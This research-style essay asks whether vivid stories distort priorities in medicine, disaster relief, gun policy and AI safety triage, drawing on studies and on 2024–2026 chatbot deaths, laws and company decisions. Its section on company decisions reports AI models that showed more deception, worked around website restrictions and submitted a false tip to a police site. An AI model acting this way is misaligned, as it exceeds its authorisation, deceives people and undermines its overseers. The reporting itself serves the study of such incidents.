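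We can't tell from the records whether the extra tests were a mistake. Doctors may have been testing too little before, and the diagnosis may have reminded them of something they should already have been considering. Similarly, family doctors interviewed for *I Can't Find Anything Wrong* said a clot they had once missed was one of the things that made them suspect another. Evidence from other emergency staff is sparse. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a 2025 review of research on teams who treat patients before they reach hospital, found two studies that dealt with availability bias. One of them found it less common than three other biases.

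To better judge whether a memorable case leads professionals astray, we need a treatment that they already use too little. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, was one. It reduces the risk of stroke from atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat, but can cause serious bleeding. Clinical trials supported its use, yet only 30% to 60% of suitable patients took it.

Choudhry and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, used Ontario health records to find doctors whose patient was admitted to hospital with a major bleed while taking warfarin. For each doctor, they compared another patient treated shortly before the bleed with one treated afterwards. They did the same for doctors whose patient had a stroke while not taking warfarin. The table shows how the odds of other patients receiving warfarin changed after each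 type of event, adjusted for the patients' other risks.

| Days after the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | −21% | −5% |
| 91–180 | −40% | +5% |
| 181–270 | −39% | +22% |
| 271–360 | −28% | +23% |

In the second period, the fall was equivalent to doctors prescribing warfarin to about 36% of patients instead of 48%. More than 90% of the patients were at high risk of stroke according to clinical guidelines, so many of those who went without warfarin probably should have had it. None of the changes after strokes was statistically significant. Prescriptions for an unrelated group of heart drugs did not change after either event, so a general shift in the doctors' habits or patients is a less likely explanation.

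Vividness alone doesn't explain this pattern. A stroke is as concrete and upsetting as a bleed, and it also happens to a patient the doctor knows. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors regret harm from acting more than harm from failing to act. The study had enough data to detect an increase of about 30% in the odds of prescribing after a stroke, but not a much smaller one. The records also don't show whether every doctor knew about the patient's bleed or stroke.

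An AI company could face the same imbalance. When a chatbot's advice harms a user, staff can trace the harm to a feature they released, but when a cautious rule makes the chatbot turn away someone who needed help, the harm is easier to blame on something else. Two equally moving stories might then affect the triage queue differently, depending on whether the company seems to have acted or failed to act.

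### A few words at the check-in desk

Healio's *How anchoring bias can impact ED diagnoses* (2023) describes the hospital study closest to the rewriting test, although it didn't involve a story. In this later research, Ly and colleagues looked at patients with heart failure who came to an emergency department short of breath. Before the doctor saw them, someone at check-in recorded a reason for the visit, which sometimes mentioned heart failure and sometimes gave only the symptom.

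When the entry mentioned heart failure, doctors were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test for a clot in the lungs, a one-third reduction according to UCLA Health's *Anchoring bias can delay testing and diagnosis*. When they did test, they ordered the tests about 15 minutes later. Yet clots were equally common in both groups over the next 30 days. The wording was not assigned at random, so patients with different entries may have differed in other ways, but the equal rates suggest that the doctors had no good reason to test one group less.

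This effect is larger than the one Ly found after a recent diagnosis, and it came from a few words on a form. At an AI company, whoever logs Daniel's report might file it under "teenage mental health" or under "safeguard failure after long conversations". The first label could lead an engineer to assume Daniel was already ill instead of looking for a fault. Rewriting the report as a plain memo wouldn't help if the label stayed the same.

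### From hospitals and councils to safety teams

None of these studies tested AI safety staff, so applying them to a safety team takes some guesswork. The hospital ratings in Chile resemble the scoring stage of triage. They suggest that a story can dominate the score even when a better statistic is presented with it, and that professional status offers little protection. The Canadian invitations are more like deciding whether to make time for a problem, and the officials' schedules seem to have mattered more there than the stories.

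The clinical records are the best guide to how people act under real responsibility, but they concern patients the doctors had treated. A triager who reads about Daniel has a weaker connection to him than that. The results better fit an analyst who has just spent two weeks investigating a case like his, and the experience would likely affect how that analyst judges the next reports. If the analyst overestimated the number of users in Daniel's position by 15%, the same proportion by which the emergency doctors increased testing, Daniel's case would score about 104 instead of 90, still well below the monitoring table's 150. A shift as large as the one in warfarin prescribing could matter more, particularly if it lasted most of a year.

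A large AI company could check this in its own records by comparing how often each analyst escalated reports about vulnerable users in the weeks before and after handling a serious case. It could use reports about unrelated faults as a control, much as Ly used thyroid tests. It would need the rewriting test to learn whether the wording also matters.

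## Do dramatic cases decide what governments and AI companies act on?

The worst disasters tend to attract both television coverage and government aid, so the correlation between the two doesn't prove that coverage brings aid. The same problem affects claims that a teenager's death produced a chatbot law, or that a headline changed a company's plans. Two studies of American policy found ways around it, one by using changes in news coverage that were unrelated to need, and the other by using events whose timing is close to random.

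### Disaster relief and the evening news

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta, a month after the massacre at Columbine High School. The American networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US government sent the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, on a quieter news day, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. The American ambassador declared the earlier storm a disaster two days later, and its victims received aid.

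*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tested whether these two storms were typical, using records of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. About a fifth of the disasters received relief from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, and about a tenth appeared on the networks' evening news.

Their method relies on the fixed length of a news programme, which makes disasters compete with other stories for airtime. They measured this competition by counting the minutes the networks gave to their top three items over the 40 days after each disaster, and by noting whether the Olympics were on. Neither measure has any obvious link to how much harm a foreign disaster does, and in the data neither was related to the number of people killed or affected.

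When the top three news items took up 2.4 more minutes, a disaster's chance of making the news fell by 4 percentage points, and its chance of receiving relief fell by 3 points. If competing news affects relief only by displacing coverage of disasters, about three in four of the disasters that lost coverage also lost relief. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate 68 in 100 when they combine both measures of competing news, with a margin of error from about 20 to 100.

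That figure applies only to disasters that were marginally newsworthy. Coverage could not have changed the outcome for the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, which was certain to receive relief, or for many small floods, which were certain not to. Averaged over all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points.

They also expressed the effect in casualties. With other factors held constant, they estimated that the chance of relief changes as follows:

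$$\Delta\,\text{chance of relief} = 0.0442\,\Delta \ln K - 0.0078\,\Delta P$$

Here *K* is the number of people killed and *P* is the number of minutes given to the top three items. A disaster that strikes when *P* is higher needs more deaths to have the same chance of relief. *P* differed by almost 10 minutes between the quietest and busiest periods in the data, so a disaster in the busiest period would need 5.6 times as many deaths. A more ordinary difference of 2.4 minutes would require about 1.5 times as many. In the invented queue, Daniel's case overtakes the monitoring table only if the team overestimates the case by more than two-thirds, so a distortion of about 1.5 times would not quite reverse the order.

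Slow disasters get the least television coverage. The networks covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5% of droughts, epidemics and food shortages. After adjusting for severity and other factors, Eisensee and Strömberg calculated that a food shortage had to kill almost 39,000 people for every person killed by a volcano to get the same expected coverage. The pattern seems to have lasted. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 135 million articles published since 2016 and found that the press still favours earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

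Droughts resemble diffuse harms because they don't happen on a single day. Yet in the American data, 30% of droughts received relief, compared with 21% of earthquakes. The average drought killed about twelve times as many people as the average earthquake, so officials were evidently responding to need as well as to television coverage. A harm that gets little coverage can therefore still get help if someone is counting the victims.

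The study is limited as evidence about storytelling because it measured whether a disaster was on the news, not how it was reported. Coverage might have informed officials, led viewers to lobby them, or made them expect credit for acting, and Eisensee and Strömberg could not separate these explanations. The Olympics may also distract officials as well as broadcasters, although leaving out the four most political Games made no difference. The estimates are imprecise enough that the one based on the Olympics alone implies that losing coverage cuts the chance of relief by 110 percentage points, which is impossible. The decisions were also small at first, since until 2002 an ambassador's declaration released at most $25,000, although larger sums often followed.

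Officials could favour visible emergencies to win votes, even if the emergencies don't move them emotionally. Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021) quotes a study by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra in which voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage, but a politician who knew this would still have an electoral reason to wait for a disaster before spending.

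### Mass shootings and gun bills

Legislators can't predict where the next mass shooting will happen, so researchers can estimate its effect by comparing states. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) compared the change in the number of gun bills in a state after a shooting with the change over the same years in other states. They counted attacks that killed at least four people, at least three of whom were neither relatives nor partners of the attacker, and excluded those related to gangs, drugs or other crime. Their data cover 169 shootings and 20,409 bills, mostly from 1990 to 2014.

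Luca and colleagues found that a mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in that state the next year by 15%, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Mass shootings accounted for about 0.13% of gun deaths. By a rough estimate, 125 people would have to die in ordinary gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one person killed in a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues caution that ordinary homicides are less random and that their victims differ in other ways, so publicity may not explain the whole gap.

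Most bills never become law. The number of gun laws enacted rose by about 9% after a shooting, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The clearest result was in states where Republicans controlled the legislature, where the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled. In the year after the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, for instance, Florida passed a law allowing teachers to carry guns. Luca and colleagues found no significant overall effect on laws that tightened restrictions. Both parties passed more of these laws after shootings that killed ten or more people, but that result is based on only 11 cases.

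The classification of laws is a weak point. Two people read a summary of each law and judged whether it tightened or loosened the rules. They agreed only 52% of the time, so the analysis that separates tightening from loosening uses just 37% of the laws. The method also cannot detect a national response, because it compares one state with others.

The study does not settle whether legislators overreact. Luca and colleagues suggest that a shooting might break a deadlock over changes that people had wanted for years. They also found 13% more bills for each extra hour of television news about guns, but the deadliest shootings got the most coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of coverage from that of the deaths. The results do show that a shocking event can put a subject on the agenda while the party in power decides the remedy, which may be the opposite of what many of the people shocked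 by the event wanted.

### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

No one has managed a comparison like these for AI policy. What exists is a sequence of events, in which two deaths stand out.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long relationship with a chatbot made by Character.AI, a company whose users create and talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and it announced new safety measures the same day. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company introduced parental controls about five weeks later.

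The federal government responded in September 2025. The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven technology companies to hand over information about their safety practices, and parents whose children had died testified at a Senate hearing, as *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* describes (Lima-Strong, 2025). In November, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company settled with several families, including Setzer's, in January 2026.

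The table sets these events beside the progress of the main state laws on catastrophic risk.

| Date | Chatbot harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother sues Character.AI | |
| May 2025 | New York enacts a law on AI companions | |
| June 2025 | | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | |
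| September 2025 | Parents testify in the US Senate | California enacts SB 53 |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243, but the governor vetoes AB 1064 | |
| December 2025 | | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| January 2026 | Character.AI settles with several families | |
| June 2026 | The US House passes a child-safety package | |
| September 2026 | California enacts further limits on chatbots | |
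| October 2026 | Eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI | |

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced AB 1064, told Lima-Strong that the outcry over the cases helped her bill pass the State Assembly with votes from both parties. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, mentions "high-profile incidents" as one of the concerns behind state chatbot bills. By late August 2026 it listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states, and 98 bills in 34 states.

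Publicity seems to have influenced chatbot laws more than the deaths themselves did. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old Character.AI user in Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Her parents did not sue until September 2025, and her death played no public part in the first chatbot laws. Her mother later approached Colorado legislators, and the state enacted a chatbot law in 2026.

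The Raine case also can't explain New York's law on AI companions, which passed as part of the state budget in May 2025, three months before the public heard of Adam Raine. Lima-Strong notes that the law drew less fanfare than California's bills. California's SB 243 was already before the legislature when Raine died. His case may have helped the bill pass, but its sponsor had introduced it after Setzer's case.

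The most affecting evidence did not always decide the outcome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the stricter of California's two chatbot bills and the one closer to what the families' supporters wanted. It would have barred companies from offering AI companions to children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. He signed SB 243, which mainly requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide.

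Congress has been slower still. A year after the parents testified, no federal law governed chatbots. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House passed its package in June 2026 by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care that senators call essential. A duty of care would make companies legally responsible for taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A Senate committee advanced rival proposals in August, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House version "toothless". Campaigners had supplied plenty of vivid material. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) includes a photograph of a memorial in Los Angeles that displayed images of 50 dead children on giant smartphones.

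The states continued to act. In August 2026, CBS News reported that the Raine family was pressing for stronger rules, in *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* (2026). Two weeks later, Newsom signed a set of child-protection bills that included limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). New lawsuits followed in October, including one concerning Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. In December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

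These laws have begun to cover more than the kinds of cases that prompted them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) explains that the earliest laws dealt mainly with disclosure and crisis procedures, whereas many of the 2026 bills also restrict features that keep people talking. Some limit chatbots designed to create emotional attachment, the harm in the monitoring table that no single user's death would reveal. If the stories about Setzer and Raine helped to pass such rules, they raised the priority of this diffuse harm as well as the consumer harms they described.

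### Laws that passed without a victim

Legislators can act without a named victim, as they did when they passed SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both laws require developers of the most powerful models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Nobody had died in the kind of disaster the laws address, and no bereaved parent testified about one.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act came about differently. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed stricter duties on developers, but Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of AI experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended that the state make developers more open about their safety practices, and SB 53 largely took that approach. New York's legislature also passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that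 brought it closer to California's law.

Newsom signed SB 53, the catastrophic-risk law, two weeks before SB 243, and legislators had begun work on both early that year. Having a named victim therefore made no visible difference to how fast those two bills passed. Counting from SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk law took over a year and a half, but the extra time was due to Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He also vetoed AB 1064. In both fields he rejected the more demanding bill and signed one that relies more on disclosure.

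This comparison is weak because it rests on only a couple of bills per field in each state, and a governor's calculations or one company's change of mind could have settled any of them. It is enough to reject the claim that governments act only on dramatic cases, but a dramatic case might still have led to stronger or earlier catastrophic-risk laws. Although SB 53 had no victim, it may also have benefited from other kinds of stories, such as fictional or hypothetical disasters.

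### Other reasons for acting on chatbots

There may be so many chatbot laws for reasons other than the emotional pull of the cases. One possible reason is that investigators can trace the harm, because a chatbot leaves a written record. In Juliana Peralta's case, police recovered the conversations from her phone. A legislator who reads them can see what the company's product wrote to a child, even if it's uncertain what would have happened otherwise. Giving such a case priority because the evidence is better isn't distortion.

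Families can also sue over an injury that has already happened, which people worried about a future catastrophe usually can't do. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots. Each one produces documents and hearings that reporters can cover, and a company facing damages has a financial reason to change its product whether or not its staff are moved by the families' stories. OpenAI's parental controls and Character.AI's restrictions on minors came after both deaths and lawsuits, so we can't tell from the sequence which mattered more.

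States also had a legal argument ready. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that many of the claims repeat those that states had just resolved with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Years of campaigning over social media had given officials arguments and lawyers they could use in cases about chatbots. They had nothing comparable for other risks, such as a model that might help someone build a weapon.

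Child protection also appeals to both parties. Of the 16 enacted laws in Gluck and Fryc's list, eight had a Democrat as lead sponsor, four had a Republican, and four came from committees or a budget. Pluribus News' *Explosion of companion chatbot bills signals legislator alarm* reports that chatbots were the leading subject of state AI bills for 2026. On guns, where the parties lack such agreement, the same kind of event led them in different directions. But if Bauer-Kahan is right that the outcry brought votes from both sides, the dramatic cases created some of the agreement on child protection.

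Company lobbying helps to explain what the laws contain, and perhaps why so many passed. In 2025, several industry groups first opposed both of California's bills. They came round to SB 243 as the alternative to AB 1064 after SB 243's sponsor made concessions, including dropping a requirement for independent audits. Children's advocates then turned against SB 243, and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics warned that it risked becoming an "empty gesture". According to Lima-Strong, two of the trade groups had each reported nearly $200,000 in lobbying in California in the first half of the year, and a coalition of start-ups bought more than 90 digital advertisements in three months.

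The pattern continued in other states. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared six bills from early 2026 that closely resembled an Oregon law but were friendlier to companies. Five of the six exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that could cover products from Google and Meta. They also limited families' ability to sue, and the strictest left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. Google publicly supported three of the bills. By late August, four of the six had become law and Arizona's had been vetoed.

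Google's support for the laws doesn't mean that it wrote them. A trade group representative told Transformer that Google was consistent about the provisions it wanted, but that he had not seen a model bill. The final laws also vary in scope. Those in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any public service that primarily simulates human conversation, as Eichen explains in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*. But NPR found that some laws enacted in 2026 will exempt most popular chatbots.

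The number of laws is therefore a poor measure of how much priority a harm has received. Sixteen laws with wide exemptions may protect fewer people than two demanding ones. Companies may also accept a weak law to prevent a stronger one, in which case a moving story can lead to quick action that changes little. The cases probably helped put chatbots on the agenda in many states, but the other factors probably did more to determine what legislators could pass. It is impossible to tell from this record how much of the priority came from the storytelling, because traceable evidence, a right to sue and a sympathetic victim were all present at the same time.

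### Three company decisions in 2026

Companies can act faster than legislatures, and some of their most expensive safety decisions in 2026 involved no victim. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, giving up a launch planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

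The decision is good evidence that a finding can get top priority without a grieving family or a newspaper campaign. OpenAI had acted without a named victim before, when it withdrew an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025. Vividness may still have played a part in the decision. A test for deception produces transcripts, and an executive who reads one in which the model lies to its user may react more strongly than one who sees only a failure rate. OpenAI had also disclosed several safety incidents in the year of the decision, which may have made its leaders more willing to hold a model back.

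On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. If that is right, the company acted on a general assessment of risk, the kind of finding that people expect to be overlooked in favour of dramatic stories.

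Outsiders know the motive only from Amodei's own account, and announcing restraint can improve a company's public image. The delay may also have done little for safety. Smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A modest step is weaker evidence of a company's priorities than a larger sacrifice, though six weeks without the main training run is still a real commercial loss.

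The third decision involved a dramatic case, and the company's response was much broader than the case. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described unintended actions its Claude models had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most instances, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

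One incident was much easier to retell than the others. In July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's headline focused on the false tip, while The Business Times used a more general one about misbehaviour on government sites.

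Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which addressed the condition that the incidents had in common. If the murder tip alone had driven the decision, the company might instead have blocked police websites or withdrawn the one model. Anthropic announced the suspension in the same report that disclosed the incidents, so coverage of that report came too late to have caused it. Staff may still have expected the headlines and chosen a sweeping measure partly to pre-empt them.

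The false murder tip was about as vivid as a finding can be when nobody is hurt, yet it did not affect anyone's priorities for weeks because nobody had noticed it. A vivid story can raise a finding's priority only after someone has detected the problem. For model behaviour that no user sees, the response may depend more on detection than on how anyone describes the behaviour.

### Why cases can't give a rate of distortion

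We can't estimate how often dramatic cases decide policy by counting the known examples, because dramatic examples are more likely to become public. To see how large the error can be, suppose a company receives 1,000 safety findings in one year, 100 of them told as stories.

| | Told as a story | Told plainly |
|---|---|---|
| Findings received | 100 | 900 |
| Findings acted on at once | 30 | 90 |
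| Urgent actions that became public | 20 | 5 |

Three-quarters of the company's urgent actions began with a plain report, but an outsider who collects the 25 public cases will find a story behind 80% of them. The three decisions above have the opposite selection bias, since two of them are of interest here because they involved no victim. They disprove the claim that companies act only on dramatic cases, but they don't show how often a dramatic case takes priority.

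Full access to the company's records wouldn't settle the matter either. It would show that staff acted at once on 30% of the stories and 10% of the plain reports. But people may write at length about the findings that have hurt someone badly, and those may deserve urgent action three times as often. If so, the telling changed nothing. To find the rate of distortion, someone would need to know

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{findings whose rank would change if retold with the same evidence}}{\text{all findings triaged}}$$

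The numerator depends on what staff would have done if they had read the engineer's memo first. That can't be observed, because they had already read the report Daniel's mother wrote. The denominator is confidential and includes findings that nobody acted on in any form. Those findings matter most to the worry about storytelling, and they are the least likely to become public.

The disaster study avoided this trap because its database included the disasters that received no relief and no coverage, which were the great majority. Eisensee and Strömberg could then compare what happened to similar disasters on busy and quiet news days. A researcher could try the same with AI by checking whether companies fix a publicly reported flaw sooner when the report appears in a quiet week. That would need a very long list of reported flaws, including the ignored ones, with the date of each fix. The relief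 estimates were imprecise even with more than 5,000 disasters, and 169 mass shootings were too few to estimate precisely the effect on laws that tighten gun rules. By comparison, NPR counted about 75 chatbot lawsuits.

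## Do vivid AI stories favour consumer harms over catastrophic risks?

Experiments can show which findings gain most from being told as stories, whereas the history of laws and company decisions can't. People who worry about storytelling usually expect consumer harms to gain most because these already have victims, but readers might find an imagined disaster more gripping.

To find the direction of the bias, an experimenter would need to run the rewriting test on both a consumer harm and a catastrophic risk. The bias towards consumer harms would then be

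$$B = (S_c - M_c) - (S_k - M_k)$$

where *S* is the average priority that readers give to the story, *M* is the priority they give to the plain memo, and the subscripts *c* and *k* stand for the consumer harm and the catastrophic risk. Suppose the story lifts Daniel's case from 5 to 7 on a ten-point scale, and lifts a report about biological weapons from 8 to 9. *B* is then 1, so storytelling favours the consumer harm, although the weapons report still ranks higher. Someone who compared only the two stories would see 7 against 9 and might conclude the opposite. None of the experiments below measures *B* itself, though one collected most of the necessary data.

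### One victim of a nerve agent

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment by Ward, Noetel and colleagues with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one short text about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. The researchers wrote two versions for each risk, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

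All the texts raised concern, and the versions with a victim raised it more (*p* = .016). If about 900 people read each type, that *p*-value implies a difference of roughly 0.1 standard deviations. That is too small to reorder much of a queue, and about the size of the donation effect that later replications failed to find. The comparison also fails the rewriting test, because the versions contain different evidence.

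Participants found the victim stories more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the difference in concern. That doesn't prove vividness caused the concern. The researchers did not vary vividness separately, and participants may have rated a text as more vivid because it alarmed them.

A figure caption in the same write-up contradicts the main text, describing the victim stories as *less* vivid to readers. The published coefficients fit the main text. They show that replacing a victim with statistics lowered concern through its effect on vividness. If the caption were right, this would mean that more vivid texts made people less concerned. The caption is therefore probably a mistake, but confirming that would require checking the raw ratings.

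The most compelling text was about one victim of a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. That case was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports. A writer can evidently invent a victim for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, so a lack of real victims doesn't have to put catastrophic risks at a disadvantage.

This result still doesn't show which way the bias runs. Nerve agents may frighten people just as much in a table of statistics as in a story about a victim. Ward and colleagues tested both versions of each risk, so their data could show whether adding a victim raised concern more for the weapons text than for the chatbot text, but they report only the average across all the risks. They also asked about concern over AI risks in general, and a reader alarmed by the nerve-agent story might not put nerve agents first when triaging findings.

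The story also obscures the scale of the risk. An AI-designed nerve agent is a catastrophic risk because it could kill thousands of people, but the story is vivid because it focuses on one victim. A triager who relied on it to estimate how many people could be affected would guess far too low. The team might take the report more seriously but still give it the wrong score.

Other methods can make distant risks feel closer without describing a victim. In two experiments in *The As-If Machine* (2026), one on science funding and one on satellites, people used an AI system to write a personal scenario about a long-term policy risk. The risks felt closer to them than to people who read an expert's scenario, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on their policy attitudes was less reliable, so a triager who can picture a future risk may not rank it higher.

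### Does worry about one risk reduce worry about another?

Even if stories make people more worried about consumer harms, they might not make people less worried about catastrophes. Public debate has mostly been about the opposite concern, with critics arguing that warnings about existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) distract people from harms that AI already causes.

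In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this distraction hypothesis in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across topics.

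The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. "Capability" is how capable people thought AI was of causing a harm, and "impact" is how significant they thought the harm would be if it happened. The *p*-values in brackets are adjusted for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
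| Capability for existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (<.01) | – | +0.25 (.01) |
| Capability for immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (<.01) | – | +0.12 (.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (.37) | +0.07 (.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (.051) | +0.11 (.67) |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they made AI seem more capable of causing those as well.

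The one contrary result is the drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement in their third and largest study and found a small, non-significant rise. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. Existential-risk headlines might therefore distract people slightly from present harms, but a large effect is unlikely.

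For safety triage, it matters more whether the effect runs in the reverse direction, with reading about immediate harms making people less worried about catastrophe. The experiments collected the data needed to test this, since people who read about immediate harms also rated existential ones. But the main text of the article reports only the effects of the existential-risk headlines. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so another researcher could calculate the reverse effect. It isn't safe to assume that this effect is also close to zero, because participants in all groups thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and firmly held worries may be harder to weaken than loosely held ones.

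The participants also read headlines rather than stories about particular people. They answered in the first half of 2024, when they had heard much less about what AI could do, so their starting levels of concern may be out of date.

Some writers expect the various worries about AI to reinforce one another, a position summed up in the title of one essay, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that talk of existential risk could distract people when it is very abstract, concerns only AI systems that do not exist yet, and explicitly plays down current harms. By the same reasoning, Daniel's story would probably not draw concern away from biological weapons unless the writer presented it as the real danger and dismissed the weapons as science fiction.

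### When messages have to compete

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a message test by the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants the public to press for rules on AI. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Because choosing one message meant passing over three others, the method is closer to ranking a queue than separate ratings of concern are.

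Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

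This supports the worry about consumer harms less strongly than it first appears to. Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, scored higher than mental health, the consumer harm in Daniel's report. The low average for mental health was largely due to one message that told a story, a first-person line about an AI therapist that had made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. So the test includes one story that made a consumer harm less persuasive.

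Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than the tactic used to present it. If so, messages about jobs and children have an advantage over messages about extinction mostly because of what people care about, which isn't distortion in the sense used here. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) supports this. Reading about AI's risks changed people's views within a single session, while describing AI in human terms had a negligible effect.

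But a single line on a survey is a weak test of storytelling, and real cases seem to attract much more attention. Trippenbach and colleagues show that Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news coverage of the deaths of Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and a man in Belgium. Searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero for years and rose with the coverage of Raine in August 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low apart from a small peak in May 2023, when leading scientists and company heads signed a public statement on extinction risk.

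The search figures compare a death with a statement, so they can't show whether the subject or the way people told it caused the difference. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the difference partly by the availability heuristic and partly by a tendency to avoid reminders of death. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. The second explanation doesn't fit the search figures well, since a teenager's suicide is also a reminder of death. It may matter more that readers can connect the case with children they know.

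### Do vivid scenarios move people who know the subject?

Triagers at AI companies know far more about AI than most survey participants do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, and randomly assigned each a short reading. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. The others were an explanation of AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk.

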